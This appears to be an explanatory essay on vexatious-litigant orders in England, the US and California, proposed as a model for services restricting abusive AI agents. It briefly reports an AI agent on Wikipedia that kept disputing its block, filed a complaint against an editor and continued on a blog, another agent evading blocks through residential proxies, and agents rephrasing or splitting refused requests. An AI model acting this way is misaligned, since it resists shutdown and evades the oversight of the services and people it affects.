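# Vexatious-litigant filing restrictions as a model for limiting AI agents that repeatedly abuse services

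## What is a vexatious-litigant order, and why compare it with cutting off an AI agent?

A vexatious litigant is someone a court has found to have repeatedly brought groundless or harassing cases or applications. Courts in England, the United States and several other countries can issue a pre-filing order, which requires such a person to get a judge's permission before filing specified kinds of case again. In England, the usual form today is the civil restraint order, which can be limited, extended or general. Online services are beginning to face a similar problem with AI agents, programs that act with little human direction and sometimes continue after the service has told them to stop.

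Ismail Bhamjee wanted to run a car-cleaning business in a yard in east London. The local council refused him planning permission, a planning inspector and then the High Court rejected his appeals, and the Court of Appeal refused to let him appeal further. He kept bringing claims as a self-represented litigant (one without a lawyer, or "pro se" in American usage). The High Court's *Attorney General v Bhamjee* (2003) records the government's count of 14 claims since 2000, nine of which repeated the same hopeless points. He sued barristers who had appeared for the other side and tried to sue judges who had ruled against him. He told the court that all he wanted was a second chance. The High Court ordered him to get permission before starting any more civil cases.

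In March 2026 an account named TomWikiAssist began writing Wikipedia articles. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, a blog post about the episode, volunteers recognised the text as machine-written, the account replied that it was an AI agent, and an editor blocked it. A blocked account can usually still write on its own talk page, where other editors leave it messages. The editor who had blocked the agent asked there what its purpose had been, and it answered at length. After another editor tried to shut it down, it posted a formal complaint about that editor's conduct and asked uninvolved editors to take the matter to a forum where it could no longer post. Wikipedia then blocked it from its talk page too, and the agent continued the dispute on a blog.

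The match is rough, because an editor's question had reopened the conversation and there was only one complaint, compared with 14 lawsuits. A second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, fits the pattern more closely. It edited a range of articles through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from home internet connections, and ignored warnings until Wikipedia blocked it. In all of these cases, a refusal settled one item, but people still had to deal with the next.

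### A gate that follows a pattern

A person under a pre-filing order can still bring a good claim, but a judge looks at it first. The wording that Parliament debated in 1896, as reported in Hansard (the record of its debates), required the person to satisfy a judge that the case was not an abuse of the court's process and that there was "prima facie ground" for it, meaning that it looked arguable at first sight. If the case is hopeless, the other side never has to answer it.

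A court can also restrict filings by requiring a fee. In 1989, the U.S. Supreme Court told its clerk to accept no more petitions for extraordinary writs (rare orders issued outside the normal course of appeal) from Jessie McDonald unless he paid the usual filing fee and followed the rules on form (*In re McDonald*). He could still request all other kinds of relief for free, as long as he did not abuse that too.

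A litigant must do more than bring one bad case before a court makes such an order. The Court of Appeal's *Bhamjee v Forsdick and Others (No 2)* (2003), an earlier round of the car-cleaning dispute, explained that judges would normally wait until a litigant had made a number of applications in a single set of proceedings, all without merit. For a wider order, they also looked for persistence in "the irrational refusal to take 'no' for an answer". English judges must now label each hopeless claim or application "totally without merit", and these labels count towards a civil restraint order.

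The English test looks mainly at conduct, though American courts often weigh motive as well. In the passage that courts quote most, Lord Bingham faulted the habitual litigant for continuing after the time to stop has come "on any rational and objective assessment". The case against Bhamjee rested on the effect of his lawsuits, regardless of his intent. This focus on conduct is a large part of why the comparison with software is worth making, since a service can establish that an agent has sent the same forbidden request forty times without deciding whether an agent has intentions.

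### Why dismissal is not enough

Dismissal ends one filing but discourages the next only if losing hurts. For most people it does, because they have paid court fees and a lawyer and may have to pay the other side's costs. District Judge John Mitchell wrote in the *Law Society Gazette* that it is unsurprising that people make repeated applications when they have no lawyer to restrain them, pay no fees and are unlikely to have a costs order enforced against them. He added that some of them cannot accept that they have lost.

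McDonald had made 73 earlier filings at the Supreme Court since 1971, and the Court had rejected his appeals, petitions and motions without a recorded dissent. His latest petition attacked a 1974 conviction for getting title to a Ford by false pretences, on a ground he had already raised there at least four times, once only 13 days before. The majority reasoned that even a repetitive filing takes some of a court's limited time, and that a litigant who files for free bears none of the cost. A first sanction does not always work. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Day v. Day* (1993) that it had withdrawn free filing from a man with 27 failed petitions in nine years, and that he had filed eight more within months.

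Four justices dissented in *McDonald*, and Justice Brennan's opinion for them remains a good argument against vexatious-litigant orders. He wrote that if the petitions were as repetitive as the majority believed, the Court could recognise and deny them in hardly any time. Preparing the order had taken far longer than processing several years of McDonald's petitions would have. The order would save time only if the Court meant to restrict many other people too, and sooner or later the Court would shut out someone with a good claim. Brennan pointed out that it had occasionally ruled for a litigant whose earlier petitions on the same issue had failed.

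His argument applies surprisingly well to agents, up to a point. A service can refuse a repeated request automatically, with almost no effort, and if repetition is the only problem, it has little reason to do more. The argument fails where each request takes a person's attention, as at Wikipedia, or has an effect before anyone can refuse it. Automatic refusal also depends on recognising the repeat. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes how this can fail. When a request times out, an agent may make a new plan, changing the details, splitting the request in two or switching to another tool, so that the second attempt no longer carries the identifier of the first. Lord Bingham noticed a similar pattern in litigants who sue again on essentially the same grounds "with minor variations". The agent's variations may be innocent, which is a reason to look at a run of requests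 before judging any one of them.

### Where the orders came from

Sir Anthony Clarke (2006), in *Vexatious litigants & access to justice*, a speech he gave as England's senior civil judge, traced the problem of vexatious litigation to the middle of the nineteenth century, when reformers simplified court procedure and people could more easily sue without a lawyer. In 1887, in *Grepe v Loam*, the Court of Appeal stopped a litigant from making further applications in his case without permission, citing no statute. Alexander Chaffers, a former solicitor, then started about 48 sets of proceedings in the early 1890s against people including the Prince of Wales, the Archbishop of Canterbury, the Lord Chancellor and numerous judges. Taggart (2004), in *Alexander Chaffers and the Genesis of the Vexatious Actions Act 1896*, holds him principally responsible for the 1896 Act, which let the Attorney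 General ask the High Court to restrict a person's access to every court. One member of Parliament, J. F. Oswald, objected that judges could already stop vexatious cases one at a time and that the bill shut the courts' doors because a single individual had made himself obnoxious. He lost by 144 votes to 41, though Brennan made a very similar complaint 93 years later.

The High Court made its order against Bhamjee under the Act's successor, section 42 of what is now the Senior Courts Act 1981. Clarke counted 175 such orders in force in mid-2006, half of them made since 1995. He observed that the growth followed another round of simplification in the late 1990s, but did not say that the simplification had caused it.

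American federal courts reached a similar result by different legal means. The All Writs Act, which dates from 1789, lets them issue orders necessary or appropriate to protect their jurisdiction. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cited authority in *In re Pointer* (2009) that the Act merely codified a power courts already had. California passed the first state law on vexatious litigants in 1963.

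### Agents, operators and credentials

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as calling tools or sending requests, with little human direction at each step. A chatbot that only produces text is not an agent in this sense. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online identity), describes agents as more flexible than conventional programs, which follow fixed instructions, because an agent chooses its next step as it goes and may choose differently next time.

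An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and on whose behalf it acts. In the Wikipedia episode, the operator was a technology executive who called the ban an "overreaction", Gizmodo reported. The model provider is the company whose AI model the agent runs on, in that case Anthropic. The service is the website, tool or platform that the agent uses, in that case Wikipedia. Many services also offer an API (application programming interface), which lets programs send requests without going through a web page.

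It matters whether a restriction reaches the agent or its operator. An editor first silenced TomWikiAssist with a string of characters that triggers a safety stop in Anthropic's models. The string failed the second time, and The Wikipedian reports evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in between.

A service recognises an agent by its credential, which may be a key, a token or an account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends tying each agent's identity to a record of its owner, its operator and the tools it may use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explains that people need to be able to establish which agent did what, and for whom. Without that link, an operator can escape a sanction by returning under a new account or key, which is called an identity reset. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent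 Systems* (2026) makes the same point about reputation systems, which don't work if an agent can return under a new identity. A litigant has no comparably easy way to escape an order, whereas South describes a registration method that lets any program sign itself up and collect credentials, and warns that it produces large numbers of anonymous clients.

### Slowing, suspending and revoking

Services restrict agents in three main ways. Throttling slows an agent by limiting how many requests it can make in a given time, but doesn't remove its access. Suspension stops access temporarily. Revocation ends access unless the service grants it again. In *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for shared infrastructure among agents, lifting a suspension restores the old credential, but an agent returning after revocation needs a new one, which the service's rules may or may not allow.

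Even revoking an agent's credential only stops future requests. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that revocation does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted, and that nobody can recall information a recipient already has. If an agent orders a hundred items one second before the service cuts it off, the order may still go through.

None of these measures is quite a pre-filing order. Throttling still lets abusive requests through, only more slowly, and suspension and revocation block legitimate requests too. The nearest equivalent would be to require someone to approve each request of the abused kind before the service acts on it, while letting all other requests through as before. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a similar check for irreversible or high-value transactions, but as a precaution by the organisation that deploys the agent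 rather than as the service's response to abuse.

### A model to learn from

Vexatious-litigant orders give services a worked-out model for restricting AI agents, with more than a century of use and criticism behind it. They are not a precedent for services in the legal sense of a decision that later courts must or may follow, and no order against a litigant binds a service in how it treats an agent.

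One ruling that does bear on AI agents came in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, lifted an order that had kept the AI company Perplexity's shopping assistant out of Amazon accounts. Rijo reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) that the judges treated the assistant as a tool and held that the shopper is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon may still set terms for its site. The court left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

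Four features of the court model might be worth borrowing. One is the list of specific past acts on which a restriction rests. The government's solicitor gave the court a schedule of 16 of Bhamjee's actions, and the footnotes in *McDonald* cite each earlier filing, so anyone who doubts the pattern can check it. A service's logs may serve the same purpose if they record what was wrong with each request as well as how many there were.

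Another safeguard is notice and a chance to reply. The 1896 clause allowed an order only after the court had heard the person or given him the chance to speak, and Bhamjee argued his own side at length. For an agent, the natural person to answer is the operator, if the service can find one. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of when platforms should have to admit agents, proposes a similar safeguard without drawing on vexatious-litigant law. Platforms could suspend or end access for documented violations, but where the risk is disputed or fixable, an agent with a recognised certificate should get notice, time to fix the problem and an appeal.

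Narrow tailoring requires a restriction to cover only the kind of activity the person abused. McDonald lost free filing only for extraordinary writs. In *Pointer*, the Eighth Circuit objected to an order that covered any civil suit the man might bring in the district, when his abuse concerned particular issues and opponents. Software makes narrow tailoring easier in one respect, because a service can switch off a single function. Wikipedia's blocking policy, for example, allows blocks that cover only some pages.

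The last feature to borrow is escalation with an end date. A mild restriction comes first, a wider one follows if that fails, and each lapses on a set date unless someone renews it. Courts have not done this consistently. Clarke describes orders from around 2000 that initially ran for two years, and broader ones that judges could impose only after the narrower kind had failed. But under section 42, as *HM Attorney General v Foden* sets it out, an order is indefinite unless the court specifies an end, and the order against Bhamjee had no time limit.

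## What must a court find and list before it restricts filings?

For federal judges in the United States, notice, a list of past acts and narrow tailoring are usually compulsory. The best-known statement of the rules is *De Long v. Hennessey*, which the Ninth Circuit, whose territory is California and other western states, decided in 1990. Steven De Long was a litigant who filed without paying court fees. A trial court, on its own initiative, barred him from filing any further case or paper there unless its duty judge first gave permission. He appealed, and Judge Hug wrote the opinion. The appeals court held that the order was too broad and set out four requirements for future ones:

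1. The judge must give the litigant notice and a chance to oppose the order before making it.
2. The judge must compile a record that an appeals court can review, including "a listing of all the cases and motions" that led to the order.
3. The judge must make substantive findings that the filings were frivolous or harassing.
4. The judge must tailor the order narrowly, so that it will "closely fit the specific vice encountered".

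In *Kabakow v. American Savings Bank Na*, the Ninth Circuit describes these as guidelines for keeping a "delicate balance between broad court access and prevention of court abuse".

The rules are strict because Americans have a constitutional right to go to court, which judges trace partly to the First Amendment's protection of petitions to the government. A pre-filing order burdens only one person's use of that right. Berzon (2014), in *Ringgold-Lockhart v. County of Los Angeles*, quoted an earlier ruling that for such a person "a Sword of Damocles hangs over his hopes for federal access", and concluded that judges should use these orders only as a last resort. Courts still use them, and in June 2025 the Ninth Circuit (2025) upheld one against a litigant named Austin after checking the same four requirements.

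### A family trust and two federal lawsuits

*Ringgold-Lockhart* shows how the requirements work, because the trial judge met two of them and failed the other two. Nina Ringgold, a lawyer, was a trustee of the Aubry Family Trust, which, according to her complaint, was meant to benefit the African American community of South Central Los Angeles. In 2005 a probate court, which handles trusts and estates, replaced her with another trustee. She fought the decision through the state courts and lost, and they declared her a vexatious litigant. She then sued in federal court with her son, Justin Ringgold-Lockhart.

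The first of the two federal cases, from 2009, had a 110-page amended complaint that named at least twelve defendants, including various judges. The complaint in the second case made eleven claims in 31 pages, and its defendants included the governor of California. The trial judge, Manuel Real, dismissed the second case. In December 2011 he ordered mother and son to get the court's permission before filing anything related to the trust or to "the administration of state courts or probate courts", though Ringgold could still act as a lawyer for other people. Real attached a list of 21 filings from the two cases.

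Judge Real was careful to give the pair notice. In September he warned them that he might declare them vexatious. In November he issued a tentative ruling, told them which federal filings and state decisions he was considering, gave them two weeks to object and set a hearing. Both filed declarations, and he heard argument before he decided. Judge Berzon, writing for a panel of three appeal judges, found nothing wrong with this procedure.

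The Ninth Circuit's *Molski v. Evergreen Dynasty Corp* (2007) cites authority that a full chance to argue in writing may be enough to satisfy the rule. The decision upheld an order against a man who had filed about 400 lawsuits. The defendants had asked for the order, so their motion gave him notice.

If a court restricts someone's filings without first giving them notice and a chance to respond, an appeals court may cancel the order, but the trial court can then correct the mistake and make the same order again. Anne Block had repeatedly sued officials and public bodies in Washington State, saying that they had targeted her for exposing wrongdoing. A trial court restricted her filings but could not show that it had given her notice, so the appeals court cancelled the order. The trial court then gave her notice and a chance to argue against the restriction, and made an identical order, which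 the Ninth Circuit upheld in *Block v. Washington State Bar Association* (2021). Another of her lawsuits, which the court had dismissed under the first order, stayed dismissed because the second order used the same words.

### Reading the list

Berzon also accepted Real's list as an adequate record because, together with his account of the litigation and his citation of a reasoned state decision against Ringgold, it let the appeal judges see what Real had relied on. When they read the entries, however, they found that several did not belong on the list.

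Real had described the filings as baseless, but he had granted one of the motions himself. Others asked to change the timetable on medical grounds, with Ringgold's medical records attached, and another was a joint request to change it. Berzon was most troubled that the list included the Ringgolds' reply to the tentative ruling. Real had invited that reply, and they had a constitutional right to make it. Real faulted them for repeating old facts and arguments, but they could hardly defend their earlier filings any other way.

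A simple count of filings would have included all of these entries. A count doesn't distinguish a successful motion from a hopeless one, or a request for medical accommodation from a fifth attempt to reopen a judgment, so someone has to say what was wrong with each item.

The order itself need not list every case, and the judge need not compile the list. The order against Molski did not name every case, but the Ninth Circuit accepted this because the trial court had a complete list of his lawsuits in that district, along with many of the complaints, and the judge had discussed a good number of them. In Block's case, the judge relied on a list in a declaration by the other side's lawyer. The Ninth Circuit (2007) held that it too needs "adequate justification supported in the record" when it uses one of its own pre-filing orders to turn an appeal away.

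### How many filings, and how bad?

To call a litigant's filings frivolous, the judge must find that their number is "inordinate" and that the claims are patently without merit. Suing often and sometimes winning does not make a person vexatious, nor does bringing one absurd case.

The Ninth Circuit has never set a number of lawsuits that counts as excessive. Judge Berzon compared the Ringgolds' two federal lawsuits with the much larger numbers that courts had found excessive in the past: 35 actions spread over 30 jurisdictions, more than 50 frivolous cases, roughly 400 similar cases, and between 600 and 700 complaints. In *Procup v. Strickland*, the Eleventh Circuit had no doubt that Procup's activities called "for some curtailment". He had filed 176 cases in a single division of one Florida district, and none had reached trial on the merits. California's statute defines a vexatious litigant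 partly by number of lawsuits, but meeting that definition is not enough by itself for a federal court to restrict someone's filings, as the Ninth Circuit (2012) held when it cancelled an order against a man named Tyler.

Nobody disputed how many lawsuits Molski had filed, so the decision depended on their content. Molski, who is paralysed from the chest down and uses a wheelchair, sued businesses across California over barriers to disabled people. The Ninth Circuit accepted that many of those businesses were probably breaking the law. It also said that neither the number of his lawsuits nor their near-identical wording would justify an order by itself, because buildings often have similar barriers and reusing an old complaint as a template is acceptable. Disability access law gives most disabled people little financial reason to sue, so a few committed people may need to sue repeatedly for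 it to be effective.

The trial judge found that Molski had "plainly lied" about his injuries. He had claimed 13 nearly identical ones in five days, all to his arms or hands and all from moving himself onto inaccessible toilets. He also tended to wait a year before suing and then claim at least $4,000 for every day that had passed. He sought at least $1,452,000 this way after scraping his hand at a restaurant in Solvang, which he admitted was "not a big injury". He had taken one of his 400 or so cases to trial on the merits and settled the others. The trial judge inferred that he was using the threat of damages to frighten small businesses into paying, and the appeals court let that finding stand. On this reasoning, a partly sound claim can still be frivolous if the facts in it are false or grossly exaggerated.

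Judges disagreed about Molski. A federal court in northern California had refused to declare him vexatious. The Ninth Circuit's *Molski, et al v. Evergreen Dynasty, et al* (2008), an order declining to rehear the case, came with dissents from two judges, one of whom later wrote the *Ringgold-Lockhart* opinion. Appeal judges review these orders lightly, stepping in if the trial judge misread the law or made a clearly mistaken finding of fact. This partly explains how two trial judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same man's lawsuits.

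A judge who cannot call the filings frivolous may find a pattern of harassment instead. Repetition alone doesn't prove harassment, so the judge has to ask whether the similar cases show an intent to harass the defendant or the court. Intent was fairly easy to find in Block's case because she had emailed the people she had sued and threatened them with more litigation.

### The mother's cases and the son

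Real also relied on the state litigation, which he called "even more extensive—and frivolous". He was entitled to count it, because a pre-filing order protects defendants as well as the court that makes it, and because a person who loses in one court and continues in another may well need to be stopped. But the state entries still needed checking. The state decision that Real cited listed fourteen appeals and similar matters that Ringgold had started and lost, and Berzon noticed that at least one of them was about a divorce.

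Berzon held that Real could not restrict the son, Ringgold-Lockhart, on the basis of the state cases, because nothing in the record indicated that he had been a party to them. Mother and son shared a grievance and a federal complaint, which may explain why Real had in effect restricted him for her history.

When the case went back, Judge Real documented how the son had taken part in the state litigation, and the Ninth Circuit upheld a new order against both of them in *Ringgold-Lockhart v. County of Los Angeles* (2016). The son's conduct may have justified a restriction from the start, but the first order was still wrong because nobody had shown that at the time.

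### Lesser sanctions first

Real's other mistake was to impose the strongest remedy without asking whether a weaker one would do. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can punish a frivolous filing by giving the litigant instructions, imposing a penalty, or making the litigant pay the other side's legal fees. The sanction may go no further than needed to deter a repeat. Real was mostly annoyed by the stream of motions within two lawsuits, and a judge has plenty of ways to control motions in a lawsuit already before him. Berzon thought it would be "extremely unusual" for such motions to justify a pre-filing order, but did not rule it out.

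The question about weaker sanctions comes from the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states. Miner (1986), in *Safir v. United States Lines Inc*, told judges to consider five factors:

1. the litigant's history, and in particular whether it included vexatious, harassing or duplicative lawsuits;
2. the litigant's motive, for example whether the litigant had an objective, good-faith expectation of winning;
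3. whether the litigant had a lawyer;
4. whether the litigant had caused other parties needless expense or put an unnecessary burden on the courts;
5. whether other sanctions would be enough to protect the courts and the other parties.

All five feed into a prediction. The judge has to decide whether this person is likely to go on abusing the courts.

In 1965 and 1966 a group of shipping lines cut their prices to drive Marshall Safir's company out of business, and they succeeded. The company's bankruptcy trustee settled a claim against them for about $2.5 million, and Safir later won a ruling about the government subsidies they had received. He kept suing for most of the next twenty years. He tried to block the sale of ships and to stop a shareholders' meeting. He asked for President Nixon's tapes, believing the administration had conspired with the shipping lines against him. The 1986 case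 was the eleventh federal action over the same events. Eleven is far below most of the numbers Berzon collected, but a court had already ordered Safir to pay costs and fees for one abusive case and he had not paid them. Miner took this as a sign that other sanctions would fail too.

The rule binds judges in the Ninth Circuit less clearly than *Ringgold-Lockhart* suggests. The court calls the *Safir* factors a "helpful framework" for its own third and fourth requirements but has never formally adopted them. When Block argued that her judge had not considered any alternative to a pre-filing order, the Ninth Circuit replied that the factors would have made no difference. That is probably right on the facts, because courts had already tried the milder remedy of making her pay for frivolous litigation in two earlier cases.

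The factor about lawyers can weigh against a litigant who has one. Molski had a lawyer in all his cases, and the trial judge counted this against him, reasoning that courts go easier on self-represented litigants because they have no one to advise them.

Other appeals courts put the same concerns in a different order. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey, first requires exigent circumstances, such as continuous abuse through meritless and repetitive lawsuits. The judge must then give notice and keep the order narrow. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and the Carolinas, borrows from *Safir*, and in *Cromer v. Kraft Foods* (2004) it gave particular weight to whether other remedies would work. The order in *Cromer* had barred the plaintiff from making "any and all filings" in his current case and required a magistrate judge's permission for filings in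 any unrelated case. The Fourth Circuit cancelled the order, saying a narrow one would have covered only that case and related ones.

### How narrow is narrow enough?

Judges seem to find it hardest to meet the requirement that the order be narrow. In *Little v. State of Washington* (Ninth Circuit, 2016), the trial judge had given proper notice, compiled a good record and made sound findings about Brenda Little, an inactive lawyer contesting disciplinary proceedings. But the order covered any complaint she might file in that district without a lawyer, on any subject, and the appeals court sent it back for that reason alone. In another case, a magistrate judge recommended barring a litigant named Burkley from challenging his 1997 convictions again, but the district judge's order covered any complaint. The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order because the district judge had not explained why it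 was broader than the recommendation.

The order against the Ringgolds was too wide in two ways, and one was its subject matter. Real thought the whole dispute was essentially about Ringgold's removal as trustee, and an order about the trust would have dealt with that. He added the administration of state courts, apparently because the second lawsuit had attacked the way California pays its judges and court staff. But the wording covered much more than pay and could have blocked a lawsuit that had nothing to do with the trust. It was also vague, and a litigant who cannot tell what an order covers may give up a good case for fear of violating it.

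The other fault was in the test for getting permission. Real had promised to approve filings that were "meritorious, not duplicative, and not frivolous". Berzon said that he should have left out "meritorious". A judge can often tell from a complaint that a claim is absurd or that the same person has brought it before, but nobody can reliably tell at that stage that a claim is good. The evidence comes later, and even deciding whether the law supports the claim may need written and oral argument from both sides. Real's test would have required the Ringgolds to show that a claim was good before they could file it, while other plaintiffs have the whole lawsuit to do so. The U.S. Supreme Court has said that a well-pleaded complaint may go ahead even if the judge thinks that proof is improbable and success "very remote and unlikely".

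By comparison, the order against Molski covered only new claims under one part of the federal disability law, in one federal district, and he could still bring those if a judge first found that they were not frivolous. Miner made a similar change to the order against Safir, which had forbidden any new federal case about the events of 1965 and 1966. The judges could not think of any remedy that Safir might still be owed, but they replaced the ban with a requirement to ask permission in case they had missed one.

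### Why make the judge write a list?

The list lets the litigant respond to specific claims, which is easier than answering a general charge of being a nuisance. For example, if the judge granted a motion that is listed as baseless, the litigant can point that out.

The list also gives an appeals court something to check. The appeal judges in *Ringgold-Lockhart* reviewed Real's decision lightly and still caught the bad entries by looking them up. The list matters more because review may come late. The Ninth Circuit held in Molski's case that a litigant cannot appeal against a pre-filing order until the lawsuit ends. Its decision in *Dobard v. United States District Court for the Northern District of California* allows a second opportunity when a court enforces the order and refuses a filing, which can be years later. By then the judge who made the order may have retired, and few people will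 remember what the litigant had done.

The list also limits the order's scope. If every entry concerns one trust, the list can justify an order about that trust but not one about all state courts. A judge who wants a wider order must find wider abuse to list. The order can likewise cover only people whose abuse is listed. If Real had written down who brought each of the state cases, he would have seen that the son's name was missing before the appeals court did.

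A reasonable objection to this requirement is that the work may fall on the victims. Someone who has spent years and a good deal of money fighting hopeless lawsuits must then list them, with an explanation for each, before a court will act. In Block's case the other side's lawyer compiled the list, and presumably somebody paid for the hours. It seems perverse that the job takes longer when a litigant has filed 600 lawsuits than when they have filed six.

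Much of this burden is avoidable. A court already keeps a docket of everything filed with it, and Real produced his list of 21 without a request from the defendants. Under the Molski ruling, the judge does not have to discuss every case in the order. Where an earlier judge has already called a lawsuit frivolous or imposed a penalty for it, as in two of Block's, the hard part of the entry is done. A careless list can also harm the victims more than a careful one. Real made his first order in December 2011, but the defendants did not have one that survived an appeal until March 2016.

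The objection still has some force when the abuse is spread across many courts. The count of 176 cases in *Procup* left out the plaintiff's filings in other federal and state courts, and a person sued in several places may be the only one who knows about all the suits. This is a better reason for courts to share their records or help with the search than for dropping the list, because a judge who has seen only part of the history is more likely to misjudge it.

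## How do filing restrictions escalate and end, and do they work?

The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 3C* divides pre-filing orders in England into three grades, so that a judge can begin with a small restriction and impose a wider one if the litigant continues. Whenever a judge labels a claim or application totally without merit, the judge must also consider whether to restrict the person who filed it. The judge records the label in the court's order, so the record builds up during the case. In principle, this spares judges from having to reconstruct it afterwards, as Judge Real did with his list of 21 filings.

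| | Limited order | Extended order | General order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers it | Two or more hopeless applications | Persistent hopeless claims or applications, which courts read as at least three | The same persistence, where an extended order would not be enough |
| Who can make it | A judge of any court | A judge of the Court of Appeal or High Court, or a Designated Civil Judge (who is in charge of an area's civil cases) or that judge's deputy | The same judges as for an extended order |
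| What needs permission | Further applications in that one case | Claims and applications on any matter related to the case | All claims and applications in the courts that the order names |
| How long it lasts | Until the case ends, unless the court decides otherwise | Up to three years, renewable for up to three years at a time | Up to three years, renewable for up to three years at a time |

The reach of the two wider orders also depends on which judge makes them. An order from a Court of Appeal judge can cover every court, one from a High Court judge can cover the High Court and the County Court, and one from a Designated Civil Judge can cover only the County Court. The other side may ask for an order but must say which grade it wants.

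### One litigant, three orders

An invented example shows how the grades relate to each other. Marion Pell sues her former landlord in the County Court over a £1,400 deposit. She accuses the judge of bias without grounds and asks him to step aside, then asks again in different words. The judge dismisses both applications as totally without merit and makes a limited order.

She now needs a named judge's permission for any further application in the case. When she wants to postpone a hearing because of an operation, she first has to send the landlord a notice explaining her request and give him at least seven days to respond. Then she writes to the named judge, enclosing any response from the landlord. The judge decides without a hearing and lets her apply. A month later she skips these steps and applies to have the landlord's solicitor jailed. That application fails automatically, so no judge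 has to make an order and the landlord doesn't have to answer.

Pell loses at trial, and the limited order ends with the case. She then sues the letting agent over the same deposit, and the judge finds that claim and two applications within it totally without merit. An ordinary County Court judge cannot make an extended order, so the case goes to the Designated Civil Judge, who makes one for two years. Pell asks five times for permission to sue the agent again, and each request is hopeless. The court can now direct that if she makes another hopeless request, its refusal will be final, and she can appeal only if the judge who refuses it gives permission.

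The extended order does not stop her from suing her dentist, the council and a bus company over unrelated grievances. When those claims also fail as hopeless, the Designated Civil Judge makes a general order for three years. In the second year, a van hits her car. She has a good claim against the driver and a judge allows it, but she has to pay the full court fee to apply for permission. According to the government's guidance, *Civil restraint orders* (2014), people under these orders cannot get the usual help with fees, though they can claim a refund if they succeed. The guidance also links to public lists of everyone under an extended or general order, and describes ignoring a general order as contempt of court, which can lead to prison.

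The order lapses after three years unless a court extends it. The rules set no limit on the number of extensions, so an order can last a very long time. Kitzinger (2026), who observes hearings for the Open Justice Court of Protection Project, mentions a struck-off solicitor whose general order the courts renewed every two years.

### How judges choose a grade

Judges may skip a grade of restriction. In *Atole Timothy Enaholo v Totally Plc & Anor*, Steyn (2025) moved Enaholo from a limited order straight to a general one. He believed the police were directing microwave radiation at him, and he had sued two healthcare providers after hospital staff suspected a psychiatric cause for his symptoms. Judges had labelled nine of his applications in that case totally without merit and had warned him three times.

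Steyn asked whether he had persistently made hopeless claims or applications, how likely he was to make more unless the court restrained him further, and what the least restrictive order was that would deal with the risk. She accepted that his belief was sincere, but it also drove him to keep filing. He had already taken his own doctors' practice and the Information Commissioner to court or a tribunal, and he kept extending his complaints to new people. An extended order would have protected only those connected with the hospital case, so she made a general order for three years.

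The case also shows how judges can miscount the labels. In July 2023 a judge who counted three gave Enaholo a warning. There were already five, but one order carried the names of different defendants and the judge had apparently not seen it. Nine days later another judge made the limited order, but it protected only the police and a former employer, neither of whom Enaholo was suing in that case. The two healthcare providers did not get the same protection until April 2024, and by then judges had labelled three more applications. Steyn lists no more after that date. The wider order may be the reason, but the claim also went to trial and ended within eight months.

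A later judge who looks at the history in more detail may count a hopeless application that an earlier judge dismissed without labelling it. The Court of Protection, which makes decisions for people who may lack the mental capacity to make their own, has its own version of the three grades, with a two-year limit on the wider ones. In March 2026, at a hearing there that Kitzinger observed, South Tyneside Council sought an extended order against the father of a young autistic man. Only two of the father's applications had been labelled, and the council asked Mr Justice Poole to count three more in hindsight. Poole refused because the judge who had dismissed those three knew about the label and had chosen to use it on just one of the father's applications.

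Poole said he would have refused the extended order even if there had been enough labels. The case was nearly over, and the father had pointed out that his son's mother could file applications in his place. Poole didn't find this argument attractive, but he had recently seen it happen in another case and thought an order would be futile. The court-appointed expert had also just concluded that the son could make his own decisions, as the father had argued all along, so the council was asking to restrict someone who seemed about to win. The earlier rulings could still have been right, since a person's capacity can change.

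The threshold of three also depends on judges agreeing about what "totally without merit" means. Kitzinger found one appeal ruling that defines it as "bound to fail" and a later one that seems to set a stricter test, that the claim has no rational basis at all. A judge who follows the first will apply the label more often, so the litigant will reach an order sooner.

### California counts lost cases

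California's 1963 statute relies more on a count of cases. Under section 391 of its Code of Civil Procedure, a person is a vexatious litigant if they have lost at least five cases without a lawyer in the past seven years, excluding small claims. Cases they left pending for two years without good reason also count. So do cases they dropped voluntarily, according to a ruling available on the legal database Trellis, because those still burden the court and the person sued.

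Jacob's *Weaponized Courts* describes the statute's other grounds for declaring someone vexatious. A judge can do so if the person repeatedly reopens a decided dispute, uses frivolous or delaying tactics in a single case, or has already been declared vexatious by another court over similar facts. California also covers groundless lawsuits against someone who has a restraining order against the litigant.

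WomensLaw's *What can a judge include in an order to end vexatious litigation?*, a guide for victims of abuse, explains that a judge can require a vexatious litigant with no reasonable chance of winning to put up money as security before continuing a case. If the litigant doesn't pay, the case ends. According to the guide, the judge can also make a pre-filing order, which requires the litigant to get permission before filing a case without a lawyer. If the litigant files without permission, the defendant can notify the court, and the case stops until a judge decides whether to allow it. Under the English rule, the defendant doesn't need to do this because a filing made without permission fails automatically.

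California's orders have no end date. Litigants' names go on a public list kept by the state's courts, and to be removed they must apply under section 391.8 and show that the facts have materially changed and that removal would serve justice. If the application fails, they must wait a year to try again. In England, an extended or general order expires unless a court continues it. The difference matters most to people who have stopped suing, because in California they stay restricted unless they go back to court.

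The state's courts have upheld the statute. The California Court of Appeal's *Luckett v. Panos* (2008) cites an earlier ruling that the statute does not violate the right to petition, because a vexatious litigant can still bring lawsuits. Jacob reports that judges nevertheless hesitate to use it because it seems harsh. The Daily Journal's *How frivolous filings drain public resources* also points out that a pre-filing order covers new cases, so it does little about a defendant who keeps filing motions in a case that someone else began. An English limited order is designed for that situation, since it applies to either party's applications.

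### Restricting first and hearing afterwards

Courts in the Canadian province of Alberta have often restricted people at once and heard from them later. They still do.

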